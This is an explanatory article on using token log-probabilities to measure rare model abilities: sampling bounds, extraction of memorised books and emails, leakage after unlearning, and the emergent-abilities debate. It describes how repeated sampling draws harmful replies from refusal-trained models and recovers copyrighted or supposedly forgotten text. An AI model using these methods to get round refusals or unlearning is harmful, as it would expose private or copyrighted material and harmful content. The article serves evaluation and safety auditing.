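# Using token log-probabilities to detect abilities that sampling misses

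## Token probabilities and the limits of repeated sampling

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a piece of text), picks one by a random draw, appends it, and repeats. Developers, auditors and governments want to know what such a model can do, including things they would rather it could not do. They usually test this by giving the model a task repeatedly and counting the correct replies. This works well when the model succeeds fairly often. But a model that succeeds once in 50,000 tries will almost certainly score zero in a test of 100 tries, the same score as a model without the ability.

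Token probabilities can reveal abilities that repeated sampling misses. An evaluator who already has a correct answer can run the model over that answer and measure the probability that the model would write it, however small. Researchers have tried this on memorised passages, multiple-choice tests, long agent tasks and harmful requests, with mixed results. Much of the inconsistency comes from confusing the probability of one exact text with the probability of getting a task right, which can differ by many orders of magnitude.

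### From logits to the probability of a text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

In softmax, the exponential makes every score positive and the division makes the results add up to 1. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Apart from rounding to zero, softmax always gives every token a positive probability, so every text has some positive probability under every model. Evidence of ability therefore has to come from how large a correct answer's probability is, not just from its being above zero.

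The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write it for a reply $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over positions, in which each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} P(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

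This product is the string probability. People usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the product quickly becomes too small for a computer to store. For example, 500 tokens with probability 0.5 each give a product of about $10^{-151}$. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The same model can generate a text or score one. To generate text, the program repeatedly samples a token, appends it, and runs the model again. A second run will usually produce a different text. To score a supplied text, the evaluator feeds in the prompt and the whole text together. The model computes a distribution over the next token at every position, and the evaluator looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the text. Scoring involves no randomness and takes a single pass. It requires an interface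 that returns probabilities for text the evaluator provides, and many commercial interfaces don't do this.

*HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare exam questions, uses token probabilities in a typical way. One of its methods generates no text. It scores each answer option by the geometric mean of the option's token probabilities, given the question, and picks the option with the highest score. The geometric mean is sensible for ranking because a long option does not lose merely for being long. The results later in this section need the full product of the token probabilities, which is the probability of sampling the whole answer, because the geometric mean is not the probability of any event.

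### What n samples can resolve

The success probability $p$ is the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly on any one try. Repeated replies to the same prompt are independent draws from one distribution, so the statistics of coin tosses apply exactly, which is not generally true for a benchmark made of many different questions.

A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each try needs $1/p$ tries on average to get its first success. The chance that $n$ tries contain no success is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$. This chance is 37% when $p = 1/n$ and 90% when $p$ is a tenth of $1/n$. The sampling threshold is therefore around $1/n$, and a model whose success probability is well below it will probably score zero. Sampling also can't distinguish between probabilities far below the threshold, such as $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$, because the sample mean is almost always 0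 for both, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

A score of zero does set an upper limit on the success probability. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained how to calculate such a limit in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons who had seen no disasters with a new operation and were inclined to call it safe. They looked for the largest risk $p$ that would still produce $n$ clean results 5% of the time, which is the solution to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small, the answer is about $3/n$. After 100 attempts that all fail, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the success probability is below 3%.

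Some papers give a slightly higher limit because they put 2.5% of the error on each side of the interval instead of 5% on one side. The upper end is then $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$, which is the form *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses. The choice between these limits makes little difference, but it is important to avoid the most common error bar, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this error bar has zero width when every attempt fails, so 0 successes out of 20 would be reported as 0% with no uncertainty. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which have an upper end a little under 4% when all of 100 attempts fail.

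Once some samples succeed, the evaluator can estimate $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error, which for small $p$ is close to $1/\sqrt{np}$, as *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) explains. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about $100/p$ samples, enough to expect about 100 successes.

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, explain that error should be measured relative to the probability being estimated, because a margin of 0.05 is tolerable around a probability of 0.1 but useless around 0.001. They also use a stricter standard that requires the 95% margin, rather than the standard error, to be 10% of $p$, which takes about $384/p$ samples.

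| Success probability | Expected tries for one success | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one | Samples for a 10% standard error | Samples for a 10% margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 300 | 10,000 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 380,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million | 38 million |

For a short question, perhaps only the first two rows are affordable. For an agent task that takes an hour and costs several dollars a run, even the first row is hard to afford.

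Whether an ability that shows up once in a hundred tries matters depends on what each try costs. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that tests AI models on cyber-attack tasks, proposes dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. On one of its challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. That cost will not deter an attacker who can retry freely. The argument is weaker where a failed attempt alerts the defender or cuts off the attacker's access, and Irregular excludes such cases.

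I would be more careful than Irregular, which treats a score of zero as a likely capability threshold. A model that fails all 100 runs could still have a 3% success rate, and at the same price per run, each success would then cost about $127.

Small probabilities also add up over many queries when no one is attacking the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. On average, the model will produce one harmful reply a day.

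### A six-token answer

Suppose a question has exactly one acceptable reply, which is six tokens long, including the token that ends it. The evaluator scores this reply and finds token probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. None is below 0.05, but their product is 0.00006, or about one in 17,000. The log-probability is $-9.72$ (natural logarithms throughout).

A second model that is 1.5 times as likely to write each of the six tokens is $1.5^6 \approx 11.4$ times as likely to write the whole string. Its string probability is about 0.00068 and its log-probability is $-7.29$, so it is much closer to answering the question than the first model.

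A test with 100 samples will very probably miss the difference between the two models. The first model scores 0 out of 100 with probability 99.4% and the second with probability 93.4%, so the chance that both score zero is about 93%. The evaluator could then conclude only that each success probability is below 3%, a bound that is 500 times the true value for the first model and 44 times for the second. With 10,000 samples, the expected numbers of successes are 0.6 and 6.8, so a difference begins to show. Measuring each probability to within 10% of its true value would take about 1.7 million samples from the first model and 150,000 from the second, whereas scoring with log-probabilities takes one pass through each model.

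Even the weaker model gives the answer a far higher probability than chance would. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give the answer a probability of $10^{-30}$. Sampling gives the same result for that model and the two above.

The example is kind to the method in one respect: it allows a single correct reply. Most tasks allow many.

### Three probabilities that are easy to mix up

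The *string probability* is the chance that a model answers a prompt with one exact text, while the *success probability* is the chance that it answers with any text a grader would accept. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) illustrates the difference with the capital of France, for which "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. A proof or a computer program has an enormous number of acceptable versions. If the six-token answer had a thousand equally good variants, each with a string probability of only 0.00006, the success probability would still be 6%, and 100 samples would contain about six correct replies.

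Both quantities hold the prompt fixed. A third one lets it vary: the *probability of a behaviour over a distribution of prompts*. If $D(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$ and $s(x)$ the probability that one reply to $x$ shows the behaviour, this is

$$\sum_x D(x)\, s(x)$$

An overall value of 0.001 could mean that every prompt produces the behaviour once in a thousand replies, or that one prompt in a thousand produces it every time. These problems have different remedies. Wu and Hilton study the second using models that always output the most likely token, so $s(x)$ is either 0 or 1 and the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. This case needs its own estimators.

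Benchmarks that collect one reply per prompt tend to blur the distinction. Angell and colleagues show how much such benchmarks can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single reply to each request, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful, and with 10,000 replies per request, even a very rare false positive can cause a request to be miscounted, so I would not rely on the exact percentages. But the gap is so wide that false positives probably don't explain all of it.

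### The string probability as a lower bound

The string probability and the success probability stand in a simple relation. Let $C$ be the set of complete replies to prompt $x$ that the grader accepts, and let $y^*$ be a reference answer, that is, a correct answer which the evaluator wrote in advance. One sampled reply is exactly one complete text, so the members of $C$ exclude each other and their probabilities add:

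$$P(\text{success} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} P(y \mid x) \;\geq\; P(y^* \mid x)$$

The inequality holds because the probability of $y^*$ is one of the terms in the sum and no term is negative. If a reference answer has a string probability of 0.01, the model has at least a 1% chance of succeeding on each sample, even if none of the samples drawn so far is correct.

A very low string probability may mean that the model cannot do the task or that it would do the task in other words, so a low probability alone does not show that the model lacks the ability.

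An evaluator can tighten the bound by adding up the probabilities of several correct answers, provided they don't overlap. Without a token to mark the end of the reply, the probability of "Paris" already includes that of "Paris, France", so adding the two counts the second one twice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) proves that the probabilities of a set of strings add up to at most 1 if no string in the set is the beginning of another. Including the end token in each answer ensures that this condition holds. It also excludes replies that give the right answer and then contradict it, which a grader might mark wrong.

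Nazeri and colleagues use a search to find a lower bound on the sum. They treat all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, explore the branches that look most likely to lead to a harmful reply, and add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. They choose branches with a heuristic, and if it is poor, the bound is looser but still valid. On one prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, their search found a lower bound of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. Ordinary sampling on the same budget produced no harmful reply and an upper limit of around 0.26, which is what a dozen failures would give. The true value lies between these two limits, which are about 13 orders of magnitude apart.

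The sum also leaves out a smaller amount of probability, because the same characters can break into tokens in more than one way ("Paris" as one token, or as "Par" and "is") and scoring normally uses only the standard division. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about how much this matters. Chirkova and colleagues (2023) found the non-standard divisions negligible, while Geh and colleagues (2024) and Vieira and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite. The bound holds either way, since leaving out some divisions can only lower it.

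The inequality also assumes that the reference answer is correct, and the model's probabilities are a poor check on that. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that a higher sequence probability does not consistently go with a correct answer, either across replies to the same prompt or across different ways of generating them.

### When the bound fails

The proof compares two probabilities under one distribution. If the evaluator scores the answer under one set of conditions and the model runs under another, the inequality no longer holds.

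The bound applies only to the prompt that was scored. If an evaluator adds a hint, or starts the reply with "The answer is" and scores only what follows, she has bounded the success probability for the altered prompt. In the second case, she can get a bound for the original prompt by multiplying by the probability that the model begins its reply with "The answer is" after the original prompt.

The temperature has to be the same too. Temperature $T$ divides every logit before the softmax, so token $i$ has a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and raising it spreads the probability out. In the toy vocabulary above, the token with probability 0.11 at temperature 1 falls to 0.018 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 0.23 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so an answer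 that contains any other token has probability zero, whatever its probability at temperature 1. A string's probability at one temperature is not enough to calculate its probability at another, because the result depends on the logits of all the competing tokens at every position.

The effect of temperature compounds over a long reply. For Phi-4, Nazeri and colleagues found a lower bound on the probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ at temperature 1 and about $4 \times 10^{-34}$ at 0.4. At 0.2, the search found nothing. The search had a limited budget, so these bounds do not track the true probability closely. For Llama 3.2 3B, on another prompt, the bound was slightly higher at 0.8 than at 1.0. Still, Phi-4's drop of twenty orders of magnitude is hard to explain by the search alone.

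Finally, the program that draws the tokens must not discard unlikely ones, which many systems do to avoid gibberish. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens at each position, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and scales up those that remain. A reference answer with even one token outside the top $k$ can then never be sampled, though the full softmax may have given it a respectable probability. In the six-token answer, the least likely token has a probability of 0.05. At most 19 other tokens can be as likely, because their probabilities have to fit into the remaining 0.95, so a cut-off at 20 will always keep it, but a cut-off at 10 may not. If all six tokens are kept, truncation makes the answer more likely than its score, because the probability of the discarded tokens is redistributed among those that remain, and the bound still holds.

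## Memorised text, where one exact string is the whole answer

Language models can reproduce some passages of their training data word for word. This is a privacy problem when the passage contains someone's phone number and a copyright problem when it comes from a novel. Testing whether a model can reproduce a particular passage exactly is the simplest use of log-probabilities, because only one text counts as a success. The string probability therefore equals the success probability, rather than only being a lower bound on it, apart from the probability of writing the same characters with an unusual division into tokens.

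To run the test, an evaluator splits a passage of training text into a prefix, which is the prompt, and a suffix, which is the reference answer. The suffix needs no end token, because the evaluator checks only the tokens directly after the prefix.

### From one greedy continuation to a probability

The older test, discoverable extraction, uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. The passage counts as extracted only if the single resulting continuation matches the suffix exactly.

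Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example of what this test misses. They prompted Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data, with 50 tokens from a training passage. Given the correct preceding text, the correct next token was the most likely one at every position in the suffix except the 37th, where it was the second most likely. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token there and never returned to the passage. With random sampling, the model has a 16.2% chance of writing the whole suffix. The true suffix was more likely overall than the greedy continuation. This can happen because choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely text.

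Hayes and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilistic extraction, which starts from the string probability $p$ of the suffix. All of $n$ independent tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one exact reproduction is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.001$, this chance is 0.1% with one try, 9.5% with 100 tries and 99.3% with 5,000. An attacker who wants to reproduce the passage with probability $q$ needs at least $\ln(1-q)/\ln(1-p)$ tries, found by solving the original formula for the number of tries. For $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.9$, that is 2,302 tries. Hayes and colleagues checked the original formula by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched it.

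They deliberately set no standard values for $n$ and $q$. Even a small chance per try may be too much for a credit card number, because someone seeking the number can test each candidate elsewhere, but the same chance would hardly matter for a stock phrase.

### How much greedy decoding misses

The main experiment used 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which are part of Pythia's training data. Each example had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and sampling drew from the 40 most likely tokens at temperature 1. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the examples from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. When sampling could be repeated as many times as needed, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%.

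These maximum rates measure memorisation less well than they seem to. With unlimited tries, a model will eventually write any suffix that the top-40 cut-off allows, so the maximum is essentially the share of suffixes that pass the cut-off, including some that nobody would ever sample. For Pythia 2.8B, the cut-off rules out about 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes.

A fixed number of tries gives a fairer comparison. For 4.4% of the examples, Pythia 2.8B has at least a 90% chance of reproducing the text within 500,000 tries. That share is more than three times the greedy rate. With only a few tries, the greedy rate is higher, so it can overstate what someone who samples a few replies will see. If a passage counts only when the model has at least an even chance of reproducing it, the probabilistic rate takes more than 17 tries to approach the greedy rate.

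Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more memorised text from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. But GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic extraction rate at every number of tries.

### Whole books

Average rates can hide heavy memorisation of particular works, which is what matters in a copyright case. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book, 10 characters at a time, and measured the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50, again with top-40 sampling at temperature 1. They counted the last 50 tokens as extracted if their probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is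 demanding because it requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 per token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen sequences from Books3, but it memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The table shows how much of two books falls within at least one suffix above a given probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his work.

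| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

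Coverage is a generous measure, because roughly 20 overlapping suffixes contain any given character and only one of them has to pass. Cooper and colleagues have more direct evidence for *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and generated the rest with beam search, which keeps several of the most likely continuations at each step. The model continued from its own output, and the program supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped. This produced a nearly exact copy of the book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

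The choice of prefix can greatly change the result. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage at the 0.1% threshold was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A low probability after one short prefix is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a passage.

### Ruling out text that is merely predictable

A suffix can also be likely because it is easy to guess. Any competent model will continue a list of the days of the week correctly, even if that particular list was not in its training data. Evaluators control for this by scoring comparable text that the model has never seen.

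Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection as a control. With 500,000 tries, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of reproducing 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron examples. Spam and office email are different kinds of text, so some of this large gap may come from the choice of control.

The book study had closer controls. Phi-4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. With Phi-4, only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* passed the 0.1% threshold, and all four were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training data ended. In one of these, a novel with about 62,000 test sequences, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached a probability of $10^{-15}$, which is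 twelve orders of magnitude below the threshold.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. The evaluator collects $N$ control passages from the same source as the candidate, such as Wikipedia entries written after training ended, and scores them in exactly the same way. The candidate's rank among them gives a p-value:

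$$r = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}$$

If the candidate were another unseen passage from that source, its score would be equally likely to take any rank, so the chance that $r$ is 0.01 or less would be at most 1%. With 99 controls, a candidate has to outscore all of them to reach that level. The guarantee depends on the controls being unseen and similar to the candidate, and both are hard to establish. A candidate that fails the test may still be memorised, since a different prompt might elicit it.

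The test shows that a model can reproduce a short passage without having memorised it. With 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia, greedy decoding with the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so around 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. The test also handles prompts that give the answer away. If the prompt contains the passage and an instruction to repeat it, unseen passages score as highly as training passages, so none of the candidates passes.

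A false-positive rate can't be estimated from a single book, which provides no population of passages, so Cooper and colleagues set the threshold using a comparable book the model had not seen. For 50-token suffixes and Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, a geometric mean probability of 0.29 to 0.38 per token. Their reliability depends on how similar the two books are, because more formulaic prose has more predictable suffixes.

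If the match is good, a suffix with a probability of $10^{-20}$ is evidence of memorisation, even though sampling it once would take $10^{20}$ tries on average. No user will see the passage by sampling from that prompt, so the same paper reserves "extractable" for memorised text that the model is nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of tries.

### Near-verbatim copies

An exact-match test rejects a copy that differs from the original by one comma, but few copyright holders would. If such near-copies count as successes, the probability of the original string is again only a lower bound on the probability of success. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than $10^{12}$ versions of a 50-token suffix differ from it in at most two tokens, far too many to score one by one.

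Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, search for the likely near-verbatim continuations. Their method keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step and extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens. This yields up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities. The method then adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The total is a lower bound on the probability of near-verbatim extraction, like the sum that Nazeri and colleagues compute for harmful replies. The search takes about as much compute as 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate by sampling takes around 100,000 samples when the probability is 0.001.

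For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact suffix and at least a 71.6% chance of writing it with five edits or fewer. The authors also compared exact and near-verbatim rates for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences, again with a 0.1% threshold for the probabilistic tests:

| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
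| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Greedy decoding that allowed small edits found slightly more memorised text than the exact probabilistic test. So the older test misses some memorised text because it requires an exact match, rather than because it relies on a single continuation. On Wikipedia articles written after the model's training ended, the rates stayed close to zero for every version of the test.

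The effect was larger for Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*. Cooper and colleagues found 1,606 sequences that fell below the threshold on exact copies but passed it when near copies counted. Of these, 1,289 had zero probability of being copied exactly, because the top-40 cut-off had removed a token in the exact text. In one case, the model had a 77.7% chance of writing a version that differed mainly in the spacing around a dash. The model may have learned the text from several editions.

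### Residual probability after unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous knowledge from a finished model by training it further, which is called unlearning. They usually check the result with greedy decoding, which has the same weakness here as in tests of memorisation. If unlearning only moves the old answer from first place to second, greedy output will no longer contain that answer, but the model may still assign it a substantial probability.

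Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how often such answers return. Their metric is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ sampled replies. When each reply scores either 1 or 0, the metric for a single question is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as for reproducing a passage. Here, though, the success probability $p$ is estimated from samples, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

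Across three benchmarks, leakage rose sharply with $k$ for almost every unlearning method. The paper attributes this to the first few tokens of an answer. Greedy decoding never picks the first sensitive token, but random sampling sometimes does, and the model then continues with high confidence. The methods ranked mostly the same as under greedy decoding, so the usual tests seem to have been better at comparing methods than at showing whether any of them worked.

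Guessing is a problem here too. One question, based on a news article, was which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant greedy replies, but each produced the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 samples. A model retrained without the material to be forgotten also produced 669 at least once in 64 samples. Because a number close to 666 is a natural guess, these samples don't show that the unlearned models remembered the article. Showing that would require a success probability clearly higher than the retrained model's.

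Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose reducing leakage by sampling replies during unlearning and adding the most revealing ones to the material to be forgotten. On one benchmark, this left almost no leakage, even with 128 samples per question. But if none of the 128 replies to a question reveals the answer, an evaluator can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a reply revealing it is below about 2.3%. If that chance were 1%, an attacker with 500 tries would still have a more than 99% chance of getting the answer. Scoring the forgotten answer directly could reveal a much smaller residual probability, especially if the evaluator also scores it on the retrained model.

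## The dispute over abilities that appear suddenly with scale

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large language models actually develop gradually, with tests too small to detect the early progress. For example, if a model's chance of solving a type of problem rises gradually from one in a million to one in two as developers build larger versions, the smaller versions will score zero on a 100-question test, and scores will then climb steeply. If progress is gradual, token probabilities in small models could give early warning of an ability, including a dangerous one, but there may be nothing to detect if small models really lack the ability.

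### The 2022 claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As models grow, performance stays near random guessing up to some critical size, then rises well above it. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collects examples of these abilities from five families of models, mostly tested with prompts that contained a few worked problems. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did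 no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Results on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, show how hard it was to predict what larger models could do. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

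Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their claim, warning that requiring a long answer to match exactly could make gradual improvement look like a jump. To check, they measured the cross-entropy loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct answer) on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. The loss fell as models grew, even among small LaMDA models whose task scores were flat.

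They did not think this settled the matter. Some of the jumps were on classification tasks, which have no long answer to match. On the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve also bent at the model size where scores began to rise.

### How steady progress per token becomes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps come mainly from the choice of metric, and secondarily from tests too small to register low success rates. Their argument starts from the fact that a model's loss usually falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows. For illustration, they assume a power law, which makes the probability of getting one token right

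$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

with $c$ positive and $\alpha$ negative, so that $p$ approaches 1 as the model grows. If an answer has $L$ tokens and the grader demands that all of them be right, accuracy is roughly $p^L$. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Probability per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
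| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | Almost none |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | Almost none |

In a ten-token answer, raising the probability $p$ of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points to accuracy, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32, although both steps remove two wrong tokens from the average answer. The probability of getting all $L$ tokens right is $p^L$. Its logarithm is $L \ln p$, so the log-probability of the answer improves as smoothly as the loss per token.

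Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. A question scores 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. A model that gives the correct option 26% and the most likely option 27% scores 0, but a slight shift toward the correct option would raise the score to 1. If many questions are this close, accuracy can rise quickly after a small change in the probabilities.

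### Testing the independence assumption

The formula $p^L$ assumes that tokens are independent and equally likely to be right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are false and offer the formula as an approximation.

The chain rule gives the exact probability without either assumption. The formula's errors come from replacing different probabilities with one average, and they can go in either direction:

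- **Uneven tokens.** Suppose nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.01. The average is 0.89, for which the formula predicts 32% accuracy, but the true figure is 0.9%.
- **Uneven questions.** Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and has a probability of 0.4 per token on the rest. The average is 0.7, for which the formula predicts 2.8%, but the true figure is 50%.

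If the formula is roughly right, each extra token should multiply accuracy by about the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with answers of one to five digits, and GPT-3's accuracy did fall approximately geometrically with length. This supports the formula for short sums but provides little evidence about long proofs, where a few decisive steps may account for most of the difficulty, as in the first example above.

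### The experiments behind the reply

In their arithmetic experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's interface, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. They scored the same outputs in two ways. As models grew, exact-match accuracy jumped when the answer had four or five digits. Token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, improved smoothly.

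They then generated more test questions so they could measure lower success rates. All the models, including the smallest, had above-chance accuracy even on exact match. Hu and colleagues (2023) later extended this approach to success rates as low as one in 100,000.

The larger test is better evidence than the change of metric. A model can reduce its edit distance without learning to multiply, by learning how many digits the answer should have or by guessing the first digit from the size of the numbers. An above-chance rate of correct answers is harder to explain by such shortcuts.

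In the second set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues scored published BIG-Bench results for emergence. The score is high when a model family's total improvement is large compared with its typical change between successive model sizes. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. That percentage would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two metrics.

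Schaeffer and colleagues also used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. They add that some jumps may be due to chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations in which to find one.

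Finally, they created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the reconstructions with an error below a cut-off, an ability seemed to appear abruptly. They got similar results by giving image classifiers credit only when they labeled several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how often this has happened with language models.

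Wei and colleagues had also rescored three written tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these metrics can also change abruptly. BLEU, for example, usually takes the geometric mean of the match rates for runs of one to four words, so an answer with no matching four-word run scores zero however many single words match. In their simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token caused a sharp fall in both BLEU and the version of ROUGE that BIG-Bench uses.

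They conclude, more narrowly than their title suggests, that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages. They explicitly do not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### Smooth scores do not give a date

Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one with four of its five digits right. Even if edit distance improves smoothly, people will still want to know when exact answers become common. Wei and colleagues similarly noted that their loss measurements did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise.

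A partial answer for exact-match tasks is to extrapolate the probability per token and convert it to accuracy with $p^L$. But small errors compound. For a 100-token answer, a forecast of 0.99 per token implies 37% accuracy, while 0.98 implies 13%, and the problems with averages add further error. Extrapolating the log-probability of the whole answer, question by question, avoids those problems but still magnifies errors in the trend.

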